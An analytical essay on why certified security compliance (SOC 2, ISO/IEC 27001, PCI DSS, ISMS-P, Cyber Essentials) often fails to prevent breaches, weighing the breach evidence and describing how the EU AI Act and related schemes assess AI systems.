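# Why certified compliance often fails to prevent security breaches, and what that means for AI assurance

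## What a compliance certificate says and how an audit produces it

Companies use security certification to show outsiders that they protect their systems and data. An assessor compares what a company does with a published standard and writes up the result. The document may be a certificate, which states that an organisation, or a named part of one, meets the standard. It may instead be an attestation report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on the company's own description of its protections. Business customers ask suppliers for these documents because they can rarely inspect a supplier's systems themselves. Some governments also require the documents by law.

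Companies with valid certificates still suffer breaches, often through a weakness that the standard required them to fix. The problem is old, but it has new importance because governments, standards bodies and private auditors are building similar checks for artificial intelligence. AI assurance means checking claims about an AI system or its developer and reporting the result to the people who rely on it. Many of its methods come from older kinds of audit, including security audits.

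### An audit from start to finish

Tarn Payroll, an invented firm with 80 staff, sells software that businesses use to pay their employees. A hospital group wants to buy it and sends Tarn a security questionnaire that ends with a request for its SOC 2 report. Pierce (2026), an auditor, writes in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* that most companies selling online software get this request during the sales process. SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) is a scheme of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and independent accountants issue the reports. Because the customer has already chosen the standard, Tarn only has to decide what the report will cover. Security is compulsory, and Tarn decides not to add any of the optional subjects, which are availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity.

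Next Tarn sets the scope, the systems, sites and services that the audit will cover. Its managers write a description of the payroll service and the people who run it. They leave out the data centre, which belongs to a cloud provider, and an old reporting tool that two customers still use. Real reports have exclusions too. ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers a service that the British hosting company runs from Manchester. ANS uses Microsoft Azure for cloud hosting, and the auditor, A-LIGN, wrote that it had not evaluated Azure's controls. It also had not evaluated seven things that ANS expects its customers to do, such as reporting a compromised account immediately.

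Each firm next writes its own controls, the measures meant to reduce a risk, to meet the AICPA's broad criteria. Tarn writes that its IT team will remove a departing employee's access within a day, so the auditor tests whether the team meets that deadline. If a competitor had promised to do it within a week, the auditor would test for that instead, as long as the auditor thought a week was a suitable design.

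For the next twelve months Tarn collects tickets, signed forms, screenshots of settings and minutes of meetings as evidence. The auditor can test a control in four ways, which A-LIGN lists in the ANS report. The auditor can ask staff about the control, watch them carry it out, inspect the records it produces, or perform it again independently. At Tarn, the auditor picks eight of the 20 people who left during the year and compares each leaving date with the date IT closed the account.

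Assessors sample because checking every item would take too long. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2025), the standard for firms that handle payment cards, assessors must draw the sample from the complete population without the client's influence. They must include every type of system in use and choose different samples at each assessment. If they find that the client's standard procedures don't work, they should test more items. The client must still apply the requirements to its whole environment, including the parts the assessor doesn't check.

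One of the eight people who left Tarn kept access for nine days after leaving. The auditor records this as an exception and must judge how much it matters. A SOC 2 opinion includes the phrase "in all material respects", which allows for failures that the auditor considers minor. Tarn gets a clean opinion, and the late removal appears in a long table of test results further back in the report.

Tarn sends the report to the hospital group, and to everyone else who asks, until the next one is ready, by which time the information in it is old. A-LIGN's opinion on ANS, for example, is dated 13 October 2025 and covers 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2025. A customer who read it in September 2026 would have learned how the controls worked at least thirteen months earlier.

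### Design and operation

Tarn could have had a Type I report sooner, which covers the firm's description of its system and the design of its controls. CPA Practice Advisor (2017) explains that a Type II report also covers operating effectiveness, which is whether the controls worked in practice over a period. For leavers' accounts, a Type I audit would assess whether closing them within a day would keep former employees out, and a Type II audit would also test whether Tarn closed them on time.

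The ANS report includes a small example of a rule that existed but wasn't being followed. One control required all staff to acknowledge the employee handbook and code of conduct every year. A-LIGN asked the head of compliance about it and read the handbook, and noted no exceptions in either test. Those two tests established only that the rule existed. A-LIGN then asked for the signed acknowledgements of 25 current employees and found that none of them had made one.

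ANS's management replied that staff complete the acknowledgement as part of an annual review, and that gaps often occur because of sickness and maternity leave. That is a strange explanation for 25 failures out of 25, especially as A-LIGN found no exceptions when it checked a sample of staff for annual evaluations. A-LIGN did not test the reply, which is in a part of the report that its opinion does not cover. It still concluded that the controls had operated effectively in all material respects. That judgement is defensible, because a signed handbook does little to prevent attacks, but a customer who read only the opinion would not know that one control had failed in every case tested.

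### How the main schemes differ

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international management system standard. It covers how an organisation runs its security, from assessing risks to auditing itself, and sets no performance threshold for any product. *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001* (Mirtsch, 2023) describes the usual route to certification, in which the firm audits itself, an external auditor reviews its documents, and a main audit then checks whether its activities match them. Certification bodies have their own rulebook, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and may seek accreditation, which is formal recognition by a higher body that they are competent and impartial. The identical Malaysian edition of that rulebook, *MS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (Standards Malaysia, 2017), classes a failure as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results,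 and as minor otherwise.

The payment card standard, PCI DSS, is more prescriptive and has narrower aims. Five card companies established it in 2006, and it applies to any business that stores, processes or transmits card data. According to SecurityMetrics' *PCI DSS Compliance FAQ*, merchants in the top tier need an outside assessment every year, while the rest assess themselves and have an approved vendor scan their systems each quarter.

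In South Korea, the state is much more closely involved in certification. PIPC's *ISMS-P*, a guide from the country's Personal Information Protection Commission, describes a statutory scheme with 102 criteria, 22 of them on handling personal data. Government bodies designate the institutions that examine applicants, and a certification committee then deliberates on the findings.

Britain's Cyber Essentials, which IASME runs with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is one of the less demanding schemes. It covers five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and patching. The basic level is a self-assessment that an outside assessor verifies, and the Plus level adds technical testing. IASME's *Important Update* (2026) says that, since late April 2026, a new applicant automatically fails if it takes more than 14 days to install a critical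 security update or leaves multi-factor authentication off a cloud service that offers it.

| Scheme | Who assesses | What they examine | How long the result lasts | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Independent accountant | The firm's description of its system and the design of its controls | Describes one date; no formal expiry | An opinion that the design is suitable |
| SOC 2 Type II | Independent accountant | The same, plus whether the controls worked | Describes a past period, often a year; no formal expiry | An opinion that the controls operated effectively in that period |
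| ISO/IEC 27001 | Certification body | The management system within a chosen scope | Usually three years, with yearly surveillance audits | The management system conforms to the standard |
| PCI DSS | Outside assessor for the largest merchants; self-assessment for most others | Set requirements for systems that handle card data | Yearly validation | The requirements were in place at the assessment |
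| ISMS-P | Designated institutions, then a certification committee | Management, protective measures and handling of personal data | Renewable, with follow-up checks | The firm's management system meets the criteria |
| Cyber Essentials | The firm, with outside verification; a technical audit for Plus | Five technical controls | 12 months | The controls were in place on the date of issue |

The durations are less firm than they look. A PCI DSS assessment is annual, but a supplier's attestation may be eleven months old when a customer wants to rely on it. PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the impact if an entity uses a third-party service provider* advises asking the card companies and banks that manage compliance whether they will accept it. In Cyber Essentials, the phrase "point in time" caused enough confusion that the 2026 changes defined it as the day of issue. The certificate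 stays valid for a year after that day, and a director now has to sign a statement accepting responsibility for keeping the controls going during that year.

### Reasonable assurance and the expectations gap

None of these documents guarantees that a firm is secure. Auditors offer reasonable assurance, which means a high level of confidence but not certainty. In a SOC 2 report, the auditor obtains reasonable assurance that the firm's controls gave reasonable assurance that the firm kept its commitments to customers. A breach the following month would not contradict either assurance. In the ANS Group report, A-LIGN lists the usual reasons why controls fail, including human error and deliberate circumvention, and warns that controls may become inadequate as conditions change.

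A note in the Standards Malaysia edition of the rules for ISO certifiers also states that every audit relies on sampling and so cannot guarantee full conformity. Under these rules, the client remains responsible for meeting the standard. A certification audit does not check legal compliance, and the client may not put the certification mark on a product, because the certification does not cover products.

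Customers often read more into the documents than this. Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit delivers and what the auditor has agreed to do. The term comes from financial auditing, where shareholders expected auditors to catch fraud and auditors replied that preventing fraud was management's job. Security audits have a similar gap. A SOC 2 report contains an opinion and a list of test results, with no pass mark, but TechTarget's *SOC 2 (Service Organization Control 2)*, a reference article for IT staff, describes the auditor as passing or failing the company and certifying that it has achieved compliance. AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* presents such reports as information for users who need to assess the risks of outsourcing, so customers still have to assess those risks themselves.

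Readers are not entirely at fault. A-LIGN restricted the ANS report to parties who understand, among other things, internal control and its limitations. But a company can put a SOC 2 logo on its home page, where nearly everyone who sees it will be outside that group. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audits of AI developers carry one of four assurance levels, so that readers can tell how much certainty each audit provides.

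### Why firms want certificates

Tarn began its audit because a hospital group asked for a report, which seems to be a common reason. In *No Silver Bullet*, Asadi, Biering and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners at 15 small and medium-sized Danish firms that develop software, and traced the demand for proof of security to clients and legislation. Certificates were one of five ways the firms met that demand, along with test reports, questionnaires, client meetings, and what the researchers call social proof.

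The law can make the certificate itself compulsory. Mirtsch notes that German authorities require energy providers to submit one. *Cyber Essentials 2026 Changes*, a page from the British IT supplier Advantex, lists insurers' requirements, government contracts and supplier checks as reasons to get certified. The NCSC also promotes the scheme partly on commercial grounds. Its *Cyber Essentials FAQs* reports that 69% of holders believe the certificate has made them more competitive.

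Some firms do want better security, and say so. Mirtsch's review of earlier research includes a 2011 study of eight certified organisations in Saudi Arabia, which gave improving security as their main motive. In a 2018 Czech study of 33 organisations the main reason was complying with regulation. These are tiny samples, and managers who have to explain an expensive project have every reason to mention security first. (Most of the 25 certified Portuguese firms in another of the studies had spent more than €50,000 on implementation and certification.)

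A firm that wants a contract and a firm that wants to keep intruders out both have a reason to write a leavers' policy and close accounts. Once the assessor is satisfied, the first firm can stop, but the second has to carry on with the systems that nobody sampled. IASME found a few firms that stopped. During Cyber Essentials Plus audits, assessors had tested a sample of devices and found updates missing. The firms installed the updates on only the sampled devices and passed. Under the 2026 rules, a retest includes a fresh random sample, and a firm that fails a second time also loses its basic certificate.

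### Ceremony and decoupling

Sociologists described this kind of behaviour long before security certificates were sold. In "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan asked why organisations keep elaborate departments, procedures and job titles that have little to do with how the work gets done. They argued that outsiders consider these structures proper and reward organisations for having them, with money and legitimacy, whether or not the structures help. The official rules often fit the daily work badly. Since enforcing them strictly would make the organisation work worse and dropping them would damage its standing, it keeps the rules but doesn't hold the daily work to them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. This can happen without anyone lying, as people assume in good faith that their colleagues are doing their jobs, and inspections that might show otherwise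 become rare or ceremonial.

Suppose Tarn's engineers share one administrator password, and nobody changes it when somebody leaves. The company has a leavers' policy, HR opens a ticket for each departure, and IT closes the personal account the same day. The eight tickets the auditor checks are all in order, but a former engineer can still log in with the shared password.

While Meyer and Rowan wrote mainly about the organisations under inspection, Michael Power, an accounting professor, wrote about the inspectors in *The Audit Society* (1997). By then, auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. An outsider finds it hard to judge surgery or teaching directly, so auditors examine the organisation's own system for controlling quality. Organisations respond by producing more of the records that auditors can examine. Power thought this could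 go wrong in two ways: staff may satisfy the auditors with paperwork and carry on working as before, or they may change their work to favour whatever leaves a record. He also thought that vagueness about what an audit delivers had helped auditing to spread, which would make the expectations gap part of its appeal.

These are general theories about organisations, so a single breach at a certified firm neither confirms nor refutes them. Some of the evidence in Mirtsch's review counts against them. Case studies of British and Dutch firms by van Wessel and de Vries (2013) found that adopting the ISO security standards improved the firms' service quality, and that the improvement was larger at firms that then got certified. If decoupling fully explained certification, the outside audit should have added nothing. Service quality is an imprecise measure, though, and comparing breach rates would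 be a much stronger test.

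## Whether certified firms are breached less often

The published evidence does not settle whether certified firms suffer fewer breaches than other firms. Critics of certification often quote a count from South Korea, where about a tenth of the firms with an ISMS-P certificate have had a data breach. Defenders prefer a count from the American telecoms company Verizon, which investigated nearly 300 payment card data breaches and found that none of the victims fully met the card standard at the time. Both counts seem to be genuine, but neither can show how certification affects the risk of a breach. The few better-designed studies, mainly of hospitals, suggest a modest benefit at most.

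### Counting the breaches

The South Korean figure is that 27 of 263 certified companies (10.3%) had suffered breaches "of varying scale". It appeared in December 2025, after a breach at Coupang, a certified online retailer, affected 33.7 million customers. The Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?* attributes the figure to PIPC and the Korea Internet & Security Agency, which certifies firms under the scheme.

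The newspaper gives no period for that percentage, so the annual breach rate is unclear. PIPC dates the start of ISMS-P to November 2018. If the 27 companies were breached at various times in the seven years since then, the average is about 1.5% a year, but if they were all breached in 2025, the rate for that year is 10%.

The denominator is also unclear. The Asia Business Daily gives 263 as the cumulative number of certified companies, but it also reports 278 certifications for 2023 alone. Some companies may hold several certificates for different services, or the yearly figures may count all certificates in force rather than only new ones. If 263 is the number of current holders, it leaves out any firm that suffered a breach and then let its certificate expire. Some of the 27 firms may also have been breached in systems their certificates didn't cover. SK Telecom's certificate, for example,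 applied only to customer services such as its T World site.

Two months earlier, a Democratic Party lawmaker had released science ministry data that looked worse. According to The Asia Business Daily's *ISMS Reduced to "Formal Certification"*, breaches in the first half of 2025 rose by more than 50% at private companies generally and by more than 75% at firms with ISMS, the narrower certificate that leaves out the privacy criteria. The lawmaker was attacking the previous government for simplifying the scheme. The article gives no counts, so the percentages could reflect small numbers, since an increase from four breaches to seven is also 75%. Breaches could easily have grown faster at certified firms even if those firms were still breached less often.

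Japan publishes much fuller numbers, which show how much a breach rate depends on what counts as a breach. JIPDEC runs PrivacyMark, a certificate for firms that handle personal information, and holders report their incidents to it or to its designated assessors. JIPDEC's *2024年度 個人情報の取扱いにおける事故報告集計結果* (2025), a summary of those reports, records 9,322 incidents at 1,866 firms in the year to March 2025. The scheme had 17,793 members at the end of that period, according to JIPDEC's *プライバシーマーク付与事業者情報* (2026), so 10.5% of them reported at least one incident.

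That is almost exactly the South Korean rate, but most of the incidents were everyday mistakes. In 3,172 cases somebody gave or delivered documents to the wrong person, and in 2,250 they sent a message to the wrong address. Only 346 cases involved unauthorised access. Even if each was at a different firm, fewer than 2% of certified firms reported unauthorised access that year.

The rate also changes for reasons that have little to do with security. JIPDEC (2021) reported a rate of 5.6% for the year to March 2021, about half the figure four years later. In 2022, Japan made it compulsory to report serious leaks to the privacy regulator. The rise is more likely to come from firms getting used to reporting than from firms becoming more careless.

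### How certified firms differ from the rest

Even a perfect count of breaches at certified firms would have to be compared with the rate at similar firms without a certificate, which the South Korean officials did not give. The firms compared would need to be of similar size, because large firms have more data to steal and more systems to attack. According to Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, South Korean law requires ISMS certification from major internet providers, data centre operators and services that had at least a million users in the previous year, among others. ISMS-P was voluntary in 2025, but it builds on ISMS, so large firms are probably heavily over-represented among its holders.

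If large firms are more likely both to be certified and to be breached, a useful certificate can look harmful. Suppose certification halves a firm's yearly risk of a breach, from 20% to 10% for large firms and from 4% to 2% for small ones. Of 1,000 certified firms, 800 of them large, an average of 84 would be breached each year, compared with 56 of 1,000 uncertified firms, 100 of them large.

| | Large firms | Breaches at large firms | Small firms | Breaches at small firms | Overall rate |
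|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 800 | 80 | 200 | 4 | 8.4% |
| Uncertified | 100 | 20 | 900 | 36 | 5.6% |

The certified firms were breached 50% more often, even though certification halved the risk for each of them. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It disappears if you compare firms of the same size.

Selection can also make certification look more effective than it is. Suppose that certification does nothing, and that careful firms have a 3% risk of a breach and careless ones 9%. If 70% of certified firms are careful and only 30% of the others are, the breach rates are 4.8% for certified firms and 7.2% for the others. The certified firms' rate is a third lower only because more of them are careful. Researchers can adjust for a firm's size, which is easy to measure, but nobody has a good measure of how careful a firm is.

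Breach counts include only the breaches that someone notices. PCI DSS requires firms to review their logs, and a firm that does so will find intrusions that another firm misses. Some firms also seek certification because they have just had a breach. Both effects would make certified firms look worse than they are, and the size of each is hard to estimate.

### The claim that no compliant firm has been breached

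Verizon both assesses firms against PCI DSS and investigates breaches. Its *2017 Payment Security Report* (2017) states that, in the nearly 300 card breaches Verizon investigated between 2010 and 2016, no organisation was fully compliant when it was breached. This is the best evidence for the broader claim, made by people in the payments industry, that no compliant firm has ever had a breach.

Verizon found no compliant firms among 300 breach victims, which is too few to be luck. Of the firms it assessed in 2012, 11% were fully compliant at the first check of their annual assessment, and by 2016 this had risen to 55%. If compliance had no bearing on breaches, and even 11% of the victims' peers had been compliant throughout, you would expect about 33 of the victims to have been compliant.

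Compliance might explain that, but so might the way Verizon judged compliance. In a routine assessment, the assessor examines samples, typically for a week or two according to Verizon, and passes the firm if they find no evidence of non-compliance. After a breach, the investigator knows that somebody got in and can follow the intruder's route to a weakness, such as a missing patch or a forgotten account. PCI DSS is broad enough that some requirement will nearly always cover that weakness.

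Full compliance is also very hard to maintain. Kawamoto (2017) notes in *Verizon Report*, a news story about the findings, that PCI DSS had more than 200 controls at the time. Missing one is enough to fail. If a firm had each of 200 controls working on 99% of days, and the failures were independent, all 200 would be working on only 13% of days. A thorough investigator who arrived on a random day would usually find the firm non-compliant, whether or not it had been breached.

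Taken as a rule, the claim is also impossible to refute. If a breach is itself treated as proof that the firm had lapsed, then no compliant firm can ever be breached, however little compliance does for security. A fair test would send the same investigators into firms that haven't been breached and have them search just as hard. A simpler test would count how many of the 300 had passed their last assessment before the breach. Verizon's summary doesn't include that number, which is the one a customer would want.

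### Studies with a comparison group

The best-designed comparison concerns American hospitals and a government programme, not a commercial certificate. To encourage hospitals to adopt electronic health records, the US government had them attest that they met "meaningful use" standards, which also covered protecting patient data. Researchers matched hospitals that attested to the first stage with others that had seemed about equally likely to do so, and compared how the number of breaches changed in each group. Fixed differences between the groups therefore do not affect the result. However, the method cannot separate the effect of attesting from that of other changes a hospital made in the same year, such as hiring a good security chief.

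Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term but did not improve further in the following year, which suggests a useful but one-time improvement. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell later. The initial rise could mean that staff were struggling with new systems or that hospitals had become better at noticing mistakes. The researchers found no link between attestation and breaches by malicious insiders.

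*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) found less encouraging results. It used data from 243 hospitals and a model in which breaches and compliance could each affect the other. At hospitals with mature security operations, breaches lowered compliance, but compliance had no effect on breaches. Perhaps those hospitals were already doing most of what the rules required. The study measured hospitals' own perceptions of their compliance, so it does not test outside audits. But the effect of breaches on compliance is a problem for anyone relying on Verizon's count. If a breach makes a firm look less compliant, checking compliance afterwards will exaggerate the link between non-compliance and breaches.

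In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) tested something close to Meyer and Rowan's decoupling, though they studied technology rather than compliance. They collected data on 938 breaches at more than 5,000 US hospitals between 2005 and 2013, and counted how many security technologies each hospital used, such as firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection. They expected hospitals with more of these technologies to have fewer breaches, but those hospitals had more. To check whether breaches were prompting the purchases, they compared each year's technology with breaches in other years, and the result barely changed.

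Angst and colleagues then used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their risk changed over the nine years. In one group, hospitals with more security technology became steadily more likely to suffer a breach, while the other showed no clear trend. They called the first group symbolic adopters, which take up technology mainly to look respectable, and the second substantive adopters, which build it into their daily work. By 2013, the estimated yearly risk of a breach was about 38 percentage points higher in the symbolic group.

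That gap is large, but the labels are an interpretation. Nobody observed how any hospital used its firewall. The model grouped the hospitals by their breach histories, so the "symbolic" hospitals are by definition those whose record got worse. Smaller, older and for-profit hospitals were more likely to be in that group, as Angst and colleagues had predicted from theory, which gives the label some support. But such hospitals may have had less money for security staff. The researchers had also predicted that teaching hospitals would be symbolic adopters, but those hospitals fell into the substantive group.

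The symbolic group must also be small. About 2% of hospitals had a breach in 2013, so a group with a risk near 40% can't contain much more than 5% of them. The breach count also depends on how a breach at a hospital chain is counted. Angst and colleagues treated it as a breach at every hospital in the chain, which gave them 515 affected hospitals for 2005 to 2010. Kwon and Johnson, using the same databases for the same years, had found 234. These problems don't overturn the first and simplest finding, that hospitals with more security technology did not have fewer breaches.

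The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies listed in the United States to have outside auditors check their controls over financial reporting every year. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (Westland, 2018) tested whether these audit opinions were related to security breaches, using 3,398 listed companies and 213 publicly reported breaches from about a decade. The opinions had almost no relation to hacking and malware breaches. This is weak evidence against the audits themselves, because the auditors look for errors in the accounts, and a hacker who copies a customer database leaves the accounts unchanged. But it does show that a clean opinion on one kind of control is a poor guide to another.

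Westland's abstract also reports a result more favorable to audits, that firms with a negative audit opinion should be breached about 8.5% more often. The regression behind it doesn't support this. It estimates that firms with effective controls had 175 fewer days until their next breach, and the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Westland reverses the sign when turning the result into policy advice. Westland also misreads an R² of 0.66% as two-thirds. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a model explains, so this model explained almost nothing. The claim that auditors had given adverse opinions in 100% of card fraud cases seems to come from reading a regression coefficient of -0.995 as a percentage. The full dataset contains only 12 card fraud cases.

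The evidence is even thinner for ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known certificate. Podrecca (2023), in *ISO/IEC 27001*, notes continuing doubts among researchers about whether security standards work. His study of 143 US-listed companies tested how certification affected their financial performance rather than their breach rates. Firms held about 85,000 of these certificates by 2020, which should be enough to compare breach rates between certified and uncertified firms.

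### Figures from certifiers and insurers

Organisations with a stake in certification report much better results. The British government says that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls in place make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. HITRUST, an American company whose certification is popular in health care, reported that 0.59% of the environments it had certified suffered a breach in 2024.

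Insurance claims are a better measure than press reports, since a firm that has lost money has a good reason to file one. Cyber Essentials may also have some real effect, because its five controls target the common, unsophisticated attacks that most small firms face. But the 92% difference is far larger than anything in the academic studies, and small firms that seek certification were probably more careful to begin with. Selection very likely accounts for a good part of the difference.

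HITRUST's breach rate is harder to interpret because it covers only certified environments. An environment can be a single system, and a breach elsewhere in the same company doesn't count. The rate therefore can't be compared directly with the higher one in the study by Angst and colleagues, where roughly 2% of hospitals had a breach in a given year. HITRUST also earns its money from certification and relies on its customers to report breaches.

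Insurers can sometimes see which individual controls are associated with fewer incidents, which may be more useful than knowing whether certification is. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' security questionnaires with their claims. Hardening, which means switching off software and settings that a system doesn't need, had the strongest association. Organisations that did it were more than five times less likely to have an incident. Multi-factor authentication helped only if the organisation used it for all remote access, all administrator accounts and all sensitive data. The clients reported their own controls, and a firm that hardens its systems probably does other things well too. Still, an auditor who records that multi-factor authentication "is in place" may not have recorded whether it covers all three uses.

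Combinations of controls may also matter. In an earlier paper on hospitals, Kwon and Johnson found that prevention and auditing policies had a more significant effect together than either did alone. This makes sense if hospitals learn through auditing that their preventive measures have stopped working.

### Compliance that lasts

Supporters of PCI DSS can accept most of these criticisms and still have a good case. They argue that the controls protect a firm as long as it keeps them working, and that breached firms had not kept all of them working. This argument does not require the certificate itself to protect anyone.

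One of Verizon's comparisons supports this better than the famous count does. Requirement 3 of PCI DSS covers the protection of stored card data. Of the organisations Verizon assessed after a breach, 80.1% failed it, compared with 23% of the firms in its ordinary assessments in 2016. Taken at face value, failing Requirement 3 is associated with about thirteen times the odds of a breach. The groups are not properly comparable, because the breaches go back to 2010, when compliance was probably much lower, and the investigators knew a breach had occurred. But those problems would have to be enormous to explain the whole difference. Requirement 3 also relates directly to the harm, because an intruder can't steal card numbers that a firm has deleted and can do little with ones it has properly encrypted.

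The PCI Security Standards Council seems to take a similar view. Troy Leach, then its chief technology officer, told Kawamoto that firms struggle most with building a process they can maintain. Compliance can lapse when the person running it leaves or the company merges with another, so he wanted firms to document the process well enough for it to survive such changes. On this view, the standard is sound and firms need to get better at keeping to it. By contrast, Avivah Litan, a Gartner analyst quoted in the same article, thought the standard was unrealistic for merchants, whose business is not security, and that banks should build a secure payment system instead.

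One defence of South Korea's scheme accepts that certified firms will have breaches. The government announced tougher audits in April 2026 (summarised by the law firm Shin & Kim, 2026). Kang Eun-sung, a security professor at Seoul Women's University, thinks both the criticism and the official response have gone too far. Kang (2026), in *침해사고와 보안 인증*, points out that a management system standard makes firms prepare a response because it assumes incidents will happen. Attackers can study a target for years, and new weaknesses appear after the audit. Some of the breached companies also held ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, but hardly anyone blamed ISO. Kang suspects that people attack the Korean scheme because the government runs it.

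Kang is right that one breach proves very little, and that a good management system may limit the damage from an attack it failed to stop. None of the breach counts would show this, since they treat a leak of 100 records and a leak of 33.7 million as one breach each. But even a scheme that falls well short of a guarantee can be expected to lower the breach rate. PIPC tells firms that they can expect ISMS-P to reduce their risk, which is a claim about how often breaches happen. The regulator is in a better position than almost anyone to test that claim, because it has a list of certified firms and receives breach reports from both certified and uncertified firms.

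The argument about maintained compliance has a different weakness: customers can't see whether a supplier has stayed compliant. Verizon found that nearly half of the companies that pass fall out of compliance within a year. Suppose full compliance cuts a firm's yearly risk of a breach from 10% to 2%, and half of all certified firms have lapsed. Certified firms then have an average risk of 6%. The council would be right that compliance works, but a customer who picked a supplier by its certificate would get half the protection the standard can provide.

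## The AI assurance regimes in force or being built

Most rules for checking AI are new or not yet in force. The European Union has the most detailed law, but its checks on high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. California and New York have passed laws that make the largest AI developers publish safety plans, but neither requires an outside audit. New York City requires outside audits, but only of hiring tools and for bias alone. Companies can also volunteer for an assessment under an international standard or a private scheme linked to insurance. Researchers have proposed much deeper audits of the leading developers.

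### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex I covers those that are regulated products or their safety components, such as the AI in a medical device or a lift. The rest come under Annex III, which lists eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, education, employment, policing, and essential services such as credit. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually its developer) must show through a "conformity assessment" that it meets requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

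Suppose Tarn Payroll, the invented software firm, adds a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool is high-risk because recruitment is on the Annex III list, but Tarn can assess it itself. *Annex VI*, as reproduced by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, sets out three steps. Tarn verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements. It then checks that its design process and its monitoring of the tool after sale match that documentation.

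Nobody outside Tarn takes part. The procedure includes no new tests, although other parts of the Act require Tarn to test the tool during development. Tarn then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. The authorities can ask to see the documentation afterwards.

Lawmakers gave their reasons for this in *Recital 125* of the Act's preamble. They accepted that complex and risky systems call for outside assessment, but limited it "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had gained their experience in product safety, and a recruitment tool poses different kinds of risk. *Article 43* lets the European Commission extend outside assessment to the other Annex III areas later, but the Commission must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough assessors.

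Biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, are the only Annex III systems whose providers cannot always choose self-assessment. They can choose it only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (European standards that give a presumption of legal conformity) or official specifications that serve the same purpose. Otherwise they need a notified body, an assessor that a member state has designated. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator takes that role. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the standards were still working drafts in early 2026. If neither standards nor specifications are ready when the rules start to apply, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body.

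### The powers of a notified body

An outside assessment covers the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation for the individual AI system. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body can have full access to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires it. It can ask the provider for more evidence or tests, and if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate ones itself.

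Access to the model is harder to get. The notified body may examine the trained model and its parameters, the numbers learned in training, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of verifying conformity and then made a reasoned request.

If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. The provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment. It also audits the provider periodically, and for these audits the provider must give it access to the premises where staff design and test the system. The Act doesn't set how often the audits happen.

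Self-assessed systems also need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count.

AI in a regulated product goes through that product's assessment procedure. A notified body that already assesses a medical device will cover its AI in the same assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Manufacturers keep that option if they also apply standards or specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

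The European Commission's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for it but must delegate the work to a notified body. The provider pays the notified body directly, and the Commission can take the work away from a body that does it badly.

### The new dates

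The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. Six days before the first date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products. Lawmakers blamed late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. They also moved AI in machinery out of this procedure and into the EU's machinery law.

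Systems already on sale are exempt for longer. If Tarn lawfully sells its first copy of the recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version without any assessment. The Act's high-risk duties begin only when Tarn significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the adopted articles.

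Once the rules apply, a provider that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms like Tarn, the limit is the lower of the two. National authorities enforce most of these rules. Where the AI Office is in charge, it can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies with its orders.

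### General-purpose models

The Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately from the systems that companies build with them. Providers of general-purpose models don't need a certificate or permission to release one. All of them have copyright duties and must publish a summary of their training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

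The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the guidance on these duties assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to them. They warned, in a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

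That guidance is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Signatories must fully assess a model's systemic risks before putting it on the market, and must report their measures to the AI Office. The AI Office accepts the code as a way to demonstrate compliance, but following it doesn't give the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

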